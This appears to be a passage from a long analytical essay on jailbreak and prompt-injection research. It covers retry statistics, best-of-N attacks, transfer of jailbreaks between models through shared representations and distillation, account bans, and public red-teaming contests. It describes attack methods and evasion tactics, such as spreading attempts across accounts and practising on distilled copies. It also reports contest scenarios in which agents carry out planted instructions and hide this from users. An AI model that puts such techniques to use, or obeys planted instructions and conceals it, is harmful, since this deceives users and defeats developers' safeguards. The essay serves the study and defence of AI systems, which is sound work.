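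Most submissions failed. With the MELON defense in place, no more than 2.4% of submissions worked on any model, yet participants still produced 69 successful injections. The scoring rules also affected these rates, because shorter attacks earned more points and people who had already won kept submitting trimmed versions, some of which failed. The success rate per submission is therefore a poor measure of how hard it was to win once.

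In several challenges, a larger share of submissions succeeded with a defence than without one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% succeeded with no defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting probably didn't weaken the model that much. Different people may have attempted the two versions, or participants may have reused texts that had worked elsewhere.

### How much does unlimited computing matter?

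Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power, so their results might not apply to one who would give up or go elsewhere if the attack took too much work.

But the search attacks didn't need much computing. The limit was 800 queries per scenario, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 13 queries without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one, which a person could send by hand in an afternoon. These medians understate the effort because they leave out scenarios that the search never broke. The gap is especially large for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting and PIGuard stopped the search in about half the scenarios.

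PIGuard's results best support the idea that raising the attacker's effort is useful. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the filter raised the median number of attacker queries from 13 to 46 and lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 71%. But the agent also completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in such filters because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

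Extra queries protect a system only if the attacker loses something by making them, such as money, time or an account. In these experiments a failed query had almost no consequences, so needing 46 queries instead of 13 made little difference. If the developer banned accounts after 20 suspicious messages, the increase could determine whether the attack succeeded.

### The arithmetic of retries

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

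1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker needs about 298 attempts for a 95% chance.

The formula works for a single request with a fixed probability of success, but it can be badly wrong when applied to an average over many requests. Suppose one request in ten succeeds on 10% of attempts and the others never succeed. The average is still 1% per attempt, but repeated attempts can never succeed on more than a tenth of the requests.

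| Attempts per request | Share of requests broken if all yield at 1% | Share broken if a tenth yield at 10% and the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% |

A developer who sees only the 1% average can't tell these two systems apart. Fixing the weak tenth would be enough for the system in the last column, but the other needs better protection everywhere or a limit on retries.

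*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses for the open model Gemma-2-9B by making 100 disguised attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. A separate classifier stopped 95.6% of attempts and let through about 440. A method in which the model itself first checks the request stopped 99.8% and let through about 20. But the self-check failed at least once on 12 of the requests, while the classifier's failures were concentrated on 10.

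Zhang and colleagues think the self-check works less well because the model judges safety again, with some randomness, each time it receives the same prompt. Resending a prompt therefore gives an attacker another chance to have it judged safe. They recommend a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same text, but they did not measure how much this would slow the system or how many harmless requests it would block.

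Repeated attempts count only if they differ. Zhang and colleagues discovered that 100 supposed attempts in an early version of their experiment were nearly identical, because they had never changed the prompt and had turned off the model's randomness. The formula would have given those repeats far too much weight. The researchers fixed the problem and reran everything.

Randomness in a model's replies also changes how attack success is spread across prompts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, the setting that controls this randomness. The average success rate of single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the odds for individual prompts became much more varied. Two temperatures with the same average success rate can therefore give very different results after many retries.

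### What happened when researchers kept trying

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how an attacker's success rate grows with the number of attempts. They made small random edits to 159 harmful requests and sent up to 10,000 versions of each request to each of eight models and defended systems. The program did not use failed attempts to choose later edits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the unedited requests when asked once. With edited versions, it answered 41% of the requests at least once within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o answered 89% within 10,000 attempts.

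These were leading models in 2024, so the figures may not hold for today's, but the way success rates grew with more attempts is still informative. If every request had been equally vulnerable, an attack that succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts would have succeeded on over 99% within 1,000. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack still failed on 22% of requests after 10,000 attempts, so some requests must have been much harder than others. Hughes and colleagues also found that the order of difficulty was similar across most of the models.

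With 500 attempts, edited prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as the unedited text did in the three text models the researchers compared. But the prompts that had worked succeeded again only 15% to 46% of the time when the researchers resent them, depending on the model, so a prompt shared online would fail for many of the people who copied it.

Hughes and colleagues noticed that the results roughly followed a power law. They used this curve to predict success after 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained where the curve comes from in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase, as the retry formula predicts. The average over all requests shrinks more slowly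 because the easy requests succeed early, and those that remain have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. When enough requests have a chance close to zero, the average follows a power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. If F(n) is the share of requests that have survived n attempts, the share that will survive a larger number N is roughly

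F(N) ≈ F(n) × (n/N)^α

where α depends on how many requests have odds near zero. Suppose 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.3. Ten times as many attempts then halve the surviving share to about 20%, and another tenfold increase brings it to about 10%. The attacker keeps gaining, but each gain takes ten times the work of the one before.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which estimates each request's chance of success separately and puts it in the retry formula, was off by 12 percentage points. This method predicts that a request that failed in all of the first 100 attempts will never succeed.

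Feng and colleagues also repeated the test with small random edits on GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model. After 1,000 attempts, the edits had succeeded on 89% or 93% of requests, depending on which automated judge was used. A more sophisticated attack, which used a model trained to write jailbreaks, succeeded more often on the first attempt, so a developer who tested each attack only once would have thought it the greater threat. But the random edits had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the trained attacker had succeeded on only 75% of requests, under the same judge that gave the 93% figure for random edits.

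Biroli (2026) disputes the power law in *Escaping Alignment*. In his tests on small open models, α grew with the number of attempts instead of staying constant. A forecast with a fixed α would then be too optimistic for the developer, because requests the model had so far refused would succeed sooner than predicted. This fits a result from Hughes and colleagues, whose forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. But most of Biroli's experiments added noise inside the model, which an outside attacker can't do, instead of editing the prompt.

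None of these curves can show that a model will always refuse a request. If 10,000 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Hughes and colleagues suggest that enough attempts might eventually get a model to comply with any request, but their data can't distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in a million tries.

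Repeating a harmful request can be enough to jailbreak a weakly defended model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent 50 harmful requests 100 times each, unchanged, and a manual check found that about 42% of the requests had worked at least once. Automated judges gave sharply different success rates for the same answers. Accurate judging matters more as attempts increase, because even a judge that rarely makes mistakes has 100 chances to make one on each request.

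A successful attack may also give the attacker little useful information. Hughes and colleagues counted a response as a success if it contained any relevant information, even if incomplete. Zhang and colleagues graded their successes on one model by usefulness and found that only 24 of the 67 successful requests had produced specific, usable instructions.

### What changes outside the laboratory

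Laboratory attackers can usually send as many prompts as their budget allows. Hughes and colleagues spent about $9 on 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o. Companies can limit how many messages an account sends, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which is about copying a model by collecting its answers, treats such measures as a limit on the attacker's queries, to the extent that he can't evade them.

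Message limits work best against attacks that need thousands of messages. If an account can send 50 messages a day, 10,000 attempts take 200 days, but a typical successful search against Spotlighting needs only 14 queries, which take a few hours at most. With a hard limit of 100 attempts per request, Hughes and colleagues would still have had more than half of their successes on the Claude and GPT models. In *AIRTBench* (2025), which tests whether models can attack other AI systems on their own, the best-performing model hit rate limits in 16.4% of its attempts and still had an overall success rate of 46.9%.

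Bans work differently, because each failure may be the attacker's last. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d. The chance that he succeeds before losing the account is

s / (s + d − sd)

If s is 1% and d is 2%, the attacker succeeds about 34% of the time, whereas with unlimited attempts he would almost certainly succeed eventually. Using five accounts one after another raises his chances to about 87%. The developer must therefore make new accounts hard to get or recognise the same person when he returns.

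Bans are also less effective against weak spots. In the earlier example, where a tenth of requests succeed on 10% of attempts, the same 2% risk of a ban reduces the share of requests that eventually succeed only from 10% to about 8.5%, because the attacker usually succeeds before being noticed. Bans help most against requests that take many attempts, while the developer has to fix the easily exploited weaknesses in the model or its classifiers.

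Thousands of slightly different copies of one refused request should be easy to notice, at least if they come from the same account. But an attacker can spread them across several accounts. *Chatter Attack* (2026), a study of how attackers can use up a provider's computing capacity, found that bans came too late and that per-account limits were less effective when requests came from several accounts. A search that learns from each reply is probably harder to detect, because it needs fewer messages and they look less alike.

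Defenders can also change the system while the attacker is still working on it. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied players who attacked one another with prompt injections and revised their own defences. Revisions worked much better against the exact attack a player had seen succeed than against variations on it. Relative to the comparison group, the success rate fell by 47 percentage points for the exact text, but by only 16.5 points for the broadest group of similar attacks.

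That still helps against people who only copy. Of the reused attacks the study counted, 64% were exact copies and the rest differed only in capitals or spacing. The study seems to have counted only near-identical texts as reuse, so players may also have reused many attacks in reworded form.

The missing number is d, the risk that a failed attempt leads to a ban. Outsiders could estimate it by attacking a live service until it banned them, but most researchers have agreed to terms of use that forbid this. The companies have little reason to reveal how many attempts an attacker can expect to make before being banned.

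## Experiments on transfer between models

An attacker who risks a ban with each failed attempt can first develop a jailbreak on a model that runs on his own computer, where nobody tracks his failures, and send it to a commercial chatbot only once it works. Angell (2026), a researcher at New York University, said in a talk that AI companies had emailed people he knows who study jailbreaks to ask what they were trying to do. Practising on one model helps an attacker against another only if jailbreaks transfer, and how often they do depends on the models, the kind of attack and how researchers count transfers.

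### How to measure transfer

Researchers call the model on which the attacker develops a jailbreak the *source* and the model he then tries it on the *target*. The simplest measure is

transfer rate = prompts that work on both models / prompts that work on the source

A high transfer rate can mean that jailbreaks carry over well between models, or only that the target model is weak. Suppose someone tries 200 jailbreak prompts on a source model, where 100 work and 100 fail, and then sends all 200 to two target models.

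| | Works on the target, of the 100 that worked on the source | Works on the target, of the 100 that failed on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Target A | 60 | 55 |
| Target B | 30 | 5 |

Prompts that work on the source model transfer to target A 60% of the time and to target B 30% of the time. Prompts that fail on the source work on A almost as often, so practising on the source helps an attacker very little against A. Practice helps far more against B, even though B is the safer model, because a prompt that works on the source is six times as likely to work on B as one that fails.

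Another check is to send the harmful requests without the jailbreak. If A answers half of them anyway, most of its 60 successes have little to do with the jailbreak. When *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) charts transfer between models, it leaves out every request that the target already answered without a jailbreak.

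### Suffixes that were meant to work everywhere

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) describes a program that uses a model's weights to search for a suffix, a short string of nonsense that makes the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The suffixes often worked on other requests and other models. An attacker could therefore find a suffix using a freely available model and then use it to attack a model whose weights they had never seen.

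Later researchers found transfer much less dependable. Meade, Patel and Reddy replied in 2024 with the paper *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. Angell said in his talk that most current models recognize such suffixes and refuse.

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between four small open models and found it uneven. For each model, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was hard to jailbreak, worked fairly often on the weaker Qwen 2.5, but very few from Qwen worked on Llama. If that holds more widely, an attacker who practises on an easy model learns little about a well-defended one. However, this result comes from a single pair of models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which are far smaller than commercial chatbots.

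### The shared-representations study

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), later published as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between models that process text in similar ways. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and ran each prompt ten times on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. An automated judge scored each of the more than two million replies from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful).

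A jailbreak's *strength* on a model is the average of its ten scores, and it counts as a *success* if the highest score is at least 0.5. A prompt that gets nine refusals and one complete answer therefore has a strength of only 0.1 but still counts as a success. This distinction matters because, for nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

To compare two models, the researchers used *representations*, the lists of numbers into which a model converts a text as it reads. They gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others whose representations were closest to it. Then they compared the two models' lists of neighbours:

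similarity = neighbour links that both models have / neighbour links that either model has

If two models agree on 60 of every 100 neighbours, they have 140 distinct links in total, 60 of them shared, so their similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. The measure works for models of different sizes because it depends only on which prompts are neighbours.

The researchers measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example above, with ties counting as half, target A would score 0.53 and target B 0.72, so a weak target doesn't get a high score just for being weak.

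Strong jailbreaks on one model were more likely to work on another when the two models were similar. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it varied widely between models with low similarity. In his talk, Angell called the correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the effect grows with model size. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

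The team read the representations four-fifths of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best. This choice probably makes the correlation look somewhat stronger than it would on new models. They also averaged the transfer scores in both directions, which hides any difference between directions, like the one between Llama and Qwen.

Jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than those that encode the request in a cipher.

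### Making two models more alike

Similar models may share jailbreaks for a reason other than their similarity, such as coming from the same company. So the team made models more similar on purpose and measured transfer again. They used *distillation*, training one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. The student served as the attacker's practice model and the teacher as the target.

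The students learned from the teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and the teachers never received a harmful request. The students also trained on 5,120 of their own earlier refusals, because training on harmless answers alone would have destroyed their safety training. In the largest pair, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters taught Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion, and their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. On average, the two models shared about 44 of every 100 neighbours before training and about 59 after. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

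Transfer from student to teacher rose in all three pairs, both for the original prompts and for new suffixes the team found by searching on the students. The gain for the suffixes was marginal in the smallest pair and much larger in the biggest.

The result for the original prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. Neither the prompts nor the teacher changed, so no prompt can have become more effective against the teacher. Only the list of prompts that were strong on the student changed. Suppose 200 prompts are strong on the student and 80 of them work on the teacher, a transfer rate of 40%. If the student then learns to refuse 60 prompts that the teacher also refuses, the rate rises to 80 out of 140, or 57%.

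One well-known persona prompt had a strength of nearly 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 but was weak on Llama 3.1. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse the prompt. This still helps an attacker, because a student model that refuses what the target refuses is a better model to test attacks on. The attacker can better predict how the target will respond, but this doesn't show that similarity makes the target easier to break.

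The experiment with new suffixes is more convincing because the searches on the altered students produced different attacks. It covered only three pairs and one attack method. Transfer also didn't closely follow similarity during training, which the team attributed to measuring similarity at only one depth. The 2025 version says the added similarity "causally improves" transfer, while the published abstract uses the more careful "systematically increases".

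### Why jailbreaks transfer

Models could have similar representations for several reasons. Two companies may train on the same web pages, one may train its model on answers from the other's, or both may use similar safety training. Some jailbreaks may transfer even between models without especially similar representations, because any model that reads well enough can follow a story or an argument. Experiments could distinguish these explanations because they predict different results.

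| Explanation | Experiment | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training data | Train otherwise identical models on collections of text that overlap to different degrees | Less overlap, less transfer |
| Imitation | Train one student on the target's harmless answers and another on an unrelated model's | Transfer rises only for the student that copied the target |
| Similar safety training | Give copies of one model different safety training, and give different models the same | Transfer follows the safety training |
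| Tricks that any capable reader follows | Reword the jailbreaks and try them on models of increasing ability | Rewording matters little, and abler models comply more often unless trained against the trick |

Shared training data is the explanation for transfer that is hardest to test on existing models. Models from the same family were more similar than models from different families, but a family usually shares its data and safety training, and often its teacher model. Isolating the effect of data would require training new models for that test, which is expensive.

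Imitation has the most direct support, from the distillation experiment. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that a student model can pick up unwanted traits from its teacher even when it trains only on harmless material. This makes it plausible that a model inherits weaknesses from a rival whose answers it learned from. It doesn't show how much of the transfer between commercial models happens this way, because outsiders rarely know whose answers a company has trained its model on.

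The case for safety training rests on studies of models' internal representations. Models represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones in a consistent way, and researchers call this difference the *refusal direction*. In Ball and colleagues' experiments, the suffixes that pushed the representation furthest back along this direction transferred best. For suffixes transferred from Llama to Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in this push roughly quadrupled the odds of success. Too few suffixes succeeded from Qwen to Llama to tell whether the same was true.

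A model that is about to answer will show less of the refusal direction, so the correlation partly reflects the outcome itself. Ball and colleagues therefore also changed the search on Llama to favour a stronger push. The share of successes rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings but fell below 1.4% at the two highest. An Alignment Forum post on *jailbreak steering generalization* also points to a common mechanism. Its researchers identified the internal change that one group of jailbreaks causes and used it to block quite different jailbreaks. They did this only within single models, so their results do not show that different models share the mechanism.

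A listener at Angell's talk raised the same issue, arguing that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet would answer harmful requests only before it. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker measure, so finding a correlation with them is a stronger result. That is a fair defense of the correlation, but the listener's example still shows that similarity on harmless text isn't enough to predict transfer.

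Persona prompts and ciphers seem to favour the explanation based on reading. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* offers another explanation for the gap, that natural language works through representations the models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. But a cipher also fails if the target can't decode it. Angell gave an example in which a model misunderstood a request with its vowels removed and replied with something harmless. Sending harmless requests in the same cipher would show whether the model was refusing or just confused. Persona prompts don't always transfer either. The one that did so well on Qwen was highly effective on only three to six of the 20 models.

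*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that jailbreaks made by directly altering a language model's representations failed on other models. With models that read pictures as well as text, attacks on the input did transfer, and attacks on the representations could also transfer if the models' representations were aligned closely enough. These results fit the idea that similarity between models matters, but they also suggest that transfer depends on whether the attack changes the input or the representations. An outside attacker can change only the input, which is the more transferable kind of attack.

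No single explanation covers both persona prompts and nonsense suffixes. A persona prompt may work because the target model responds to its meaning, but that can hardly explain why a nonsense suffix works. A single transfer score that pools many types of jailbreak may therefore average over different causes.

All of these experiments move a finished prompt from one model to another. However, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Climbing the Hill* that a language model trained to attack one leading model could also write successful prompt injections against others it had not trained against.

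### What laboratory transfer leaves out

Ball et al. and Angell et al. tested models without the filters and account checks that surround a commercial chatbot, so their transfer rates measure only how often a jailbreak gets past a model's training.

Transfer makes bans less effective. The attacker in the earlier example, with a 1% chance of success per attempt and a 2% risk of a ban per failure, succeeded about 34% of the time. If he first practises on another model and arrives with prompts that each have a 30% chance of working, the transfer rate for target B, he succeeds about 96% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent.

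A safeguard classifier can greatly reduce the attacker's chance of success. If it blocks nine in ten of the prompts that would have worked, the chance per attempt falls to 3%, and the attacker succeeds before a ban about 61% of the time. If the company also reviews flagged accounts, so that each failure carries a 20% risk of a ban, that figure drops to 13%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a transfer rate alone is a poor guide to the risk a commercial service faces.

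Nine in ten may be too low, because the attacker chose his prompts on a model that had no classifier. He could practise on one company's classifier before attacking another's, but the two companies have probably written different rules and trained on different examples. Companies that train their classifiers on the same public collections of jailbreaks, however, may leave the same gaps. Neither team measured whether a prompt that passes one company's classifier also passes another's. For an attacker who already has a working jailbreak for one chatbot, that may matter more than how similar the models are. He can also give up on transfer and use whichever model is weakest.

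Angell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers should put more effort into separate classifiers. They argue that an attacker can copy a model's behaviour by distillation and practise on the copy, however well the developer trained the original to refuse, whereas the developer can update a classifier independently of the model. They didn't test a classifier, so they are inferring this from how well their distilled models worked as practice models.

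Distillation would also be hard to spot through account monitoring. The student models in the experiment needed only answers to ordinary instructions, so a system that looks for harmful requests would have had nothing to flag. A company could still notice the volume, since 52,000 requests is a lot for one customer. The experiment's targets were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and a small student model may resemble a leading commercial model much less closely.

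## Public red-teaming competitions

In a public red-teaming competition, hundreds of people rewrite their failed attempts at the same time, whereas researchers running a transfer experiment move finished prompts from one model to another without rewriting the ones that fail. Prizes encourage competitors to keep trying. The organisers log every attempt, including the failures that attackers elsewhere rarely report, and score them all by the same rules. Companies normally don't patch their models during a round, so a competition shows how attackers adapt to a fixed defence.

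Two projects from 2023 showed that crowds could produce large numbers of attacks. The HackAPrompt contest collected more than 600,000 prompts, mostly meant to make a model print a set phrase. Tensor Trust was an online game in which players wrote instructions to protect a pretend bank account and wrote prompts to break into other players' accounts. Later contests dropped these artificial goals and had people attack models doing simulated jobs.

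The largest public red-teaming competitions have run on Arena, a website owned by Gray Swan, a security company that two Carnegie Mellon professors founded in 2023. About 15,000 people use the site, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*.

### The 2025 agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports on a month-long contest that began on 8 March 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models working as agents in 44 simulated settings, with tools to use and rules to follow. In one setting, a shopping assistant had information that its customer was 14, and the attacker had to get it to buy the boy a gun. The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes for the number of successful attacks, speed and being first to break a model. Automated judges scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to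 experts at British and American government institutes.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. They got every model to produce every kind of forbidden behaviour. Instructions planted in outside material worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. Both figures are above 3.4%, presumably because a session can contain several attempts.

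Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each pairing of model and behaviour, and ran them against 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, they succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten, they succeeded on nearly all of them for most models, and the remaining models took up to about 100. An attacker without such a collection would need more attempts. The collection also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, so someone who had it could attack a new model without practising on it.

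In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk later that year, one of the organisers said the transfer rate was 15% to 50%, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken the most resistant models transferred best, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses.

Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored much better on tests of ability, but its resistance to attacks did not improve to match. More time to reason helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. Across all the models, the more capable ones resisted attacks somewhat better on average, but there were so many exceptions that a model's ability was a poor predictor of its resistance.

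OpenAI's o3 was added to the competition late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. By then, participants had spent weeks testing attacks on other models and could immediately try the best attacks on o3.

### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Arena contest that dealt only with planted instructions. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. An attack usually counted only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

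In one scenario, a customer asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The assistant reads the existing reviews, one of which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the assistant posts a one-star review but tells the customer that it posted five stars. A program checks the action, and a language model scores the reply.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. For four models, the published figures are enough to separate obedience from concealment. The middle column gives the share of harmful actions after which the reply also passed. The Claude figures in the first column are the last column divided by the middle one.

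| Model | Attempts that led to the harmful action | Of those, reply also passed | Counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 16% | 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 3% | 37% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2% | 24% | 0.5% |

Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.5 and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the 13 models tested. Opus carried out the harmful action at about four times its headline attack success rate, but its reply usually revealed the attack. That helps a customer who can delete a bad review, but much less if the agent has already sent his files to a stranger, so the first column is the better measure for such cases.

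Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main contest and Opus in 13. Opus could still be vulnerable in the other 24. It received about 12,000 attempts, or about 320 per scenario if participants spread them evenly. Even if 320 independent attempts at a scenario all failed, the true success rate could be nearly 1% per attempt.

The ranking doesn't seem to reflect how much attention each model got from attackers, because most models had between 130 and 160 attackers and the website hid the models' names. Ability was again a poor predictor of how well a model resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks on Gemini succeeded at nearly twice the rate, 8.5% against 4.8%. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better, but Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a company trains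 its models matters more than ability.

Ten of the models ran with their reasoning mode off, while Gemini, Kimi K2 and Haiku ran with it on, so the comparison wasn't completely even. Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the contest and commented on its design and the paper.

### Successes rose in step with attempts

Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that for every model, successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of a plateau.

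By contrast, the gains shrank as attempts increased in the retry experiments by Hughes and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Hughes and colleagues counted each request only once, while Dziemian and colleagues counted every successful text except exact duplicates. A participant who had broken a scenario could therefore change a few words and score again. New scenarios in the contest's second wave also gave participants new easy targets.

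The straight line therefore shows that participants as a group neither ran out of successful attacks nor became much better at finding them. It doesn't show that the models had an endless supply of separate weaknesses. For some models, the line steepened for a while. With Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, this happened when participants discovered templates that worked in many scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that even a 0.5% success rate is a meaningful risk, since an agent may read thousands of outside texts a day. But the rate applies only to hostile texts. If ten of the 5,000 texts an agent reads each day contain an attack as good as the average attempt in the contest, one would succeed against Opus about every 20 days.

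### How much depends on a few people

The 50 most active participants, about one in nine, accounted for roughly 88% of both attempts and successes. They averaged nearly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each. The other 414 people averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes.

Dziemian and colleagues attribute much of the result to a small number of skilled participants. However, if the 50 people with the most successful attacks were also the 50 who made the most attempts, their success rate per attempt was no better than everyone else's, and they succeeded more often because they tried more often. They may still have been more skilled if they chose the hardest models and scenarios, where even good attackers fail more often.

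The templates are better evidence of skill. Dziemian and colleagues compared the wording of successful attacks and found five groups of near-copies that each worked in at least three scenarios. One participant wrote all the attacks in the largest group, and three of the other groups also had a single author each. The most productive template accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

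Dziemian and colleagues call such templates universal, but their standard is much looser than the ones developers use for universal jailbreaks. The 63 attacks can cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of nine models and 21 scenarios. Still, the template saved its author a lot of work, because he only had to change a few words for each new scenario.

The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, such as claiming authority, inventing an emergency or promising rewards, nearly all of which succeeded between 3% and 4.3% of the time. Only appeals to emotion, switching languages and redefining words fell below 2%. Most attempts combined several strategies, so these averages are weak evidence about any single one, but they suggest that execution matters more than the choice of strategy.

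A developer looking for weaknesses may gain more from one person who returns every month than from hundreds of casual visitors. Forbes profiled one such participant, a 23-year-old security engineer who began breaking models for fun. In almost a year, he took on more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000.

Because successes are concentrated among a few attackers, a crowd's failure is also hard to interpret. Willison (2026) blogged about a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to trick an AI assistant failed. He took this as a sign that training against prompt injection was working, but added that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 6,000 failures would put that chance below about 0.05%. But if success depends on whether one of a few dozen people takes part, the number of attempts is weak evidence that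 the assistant is secure.

### Attacks that participants carried between models

The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. Attacks that had beaten a strong model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare.

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
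| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Many attacks that succeeded in the contest failed when repeated against the same model. The contest tested each attack only once, so some of the original successes were partly luck.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models exploit basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions, whereas simpler tricks also work on weak models. Differences in scenario difficulty could also explain part of the pattern. Only 44 attacks in the collection succeeded against Opus, and they covered just 13 scenarios, probably the easiest ones. The successful attacks on Qwen covered many more scenarios, including some in which nobody broke Opus. A fairer test would compare attacks on both models from the same 13 scenarios.

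The researchers also caution that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may inflate the transfer figures. For example, a participant might develop an attack on Qwen, improve it until it also works on GPT-5, and then use it to break Opus. The records would show an attack on Opus that transfers well to Qwen and GPT-5, even though the participant developed it on those models. Participants who work from weak models to strong ones would produce the same lopsided pattern as in the table.

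The contest's transfer rates are a poor measure of how alike the models are, because contestants adapted their prompts from one model to the next. The experiments by Ball and colleagues and by Angell and colleagues are better evidence of whether two models share a weakness, since nobody adapted the original prompts. The contest is more useful for studying how attacks spread. Attackers outside a contest also start with a method that has worked elsewhere and revise it for the next target, so the transfer rates are a reasonable indication of what an attacker gains by keeping old attacks.

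In one respect, attacks were harder to spread in the contest than elsewhere. Each participant saw a different set of false names for the models, so participants couldn't tell each other which attack worked on which model. They could still share the text of an attack, or arrive at similar texts independently because they knew the same published techniques.

### Are newer models harder to break?

The contest now runs in repeated rounds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, lists rounds at the end of 2025, in the first quarter of 2026, and in April, June, July and August. Success rates are hard to compare across rounds because the organisers add new scenarios as well as new models. If the rate falls, the models may have improved or the scenarios may have become harder. Including the same old model in every round would help to distinguish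 these explanations.

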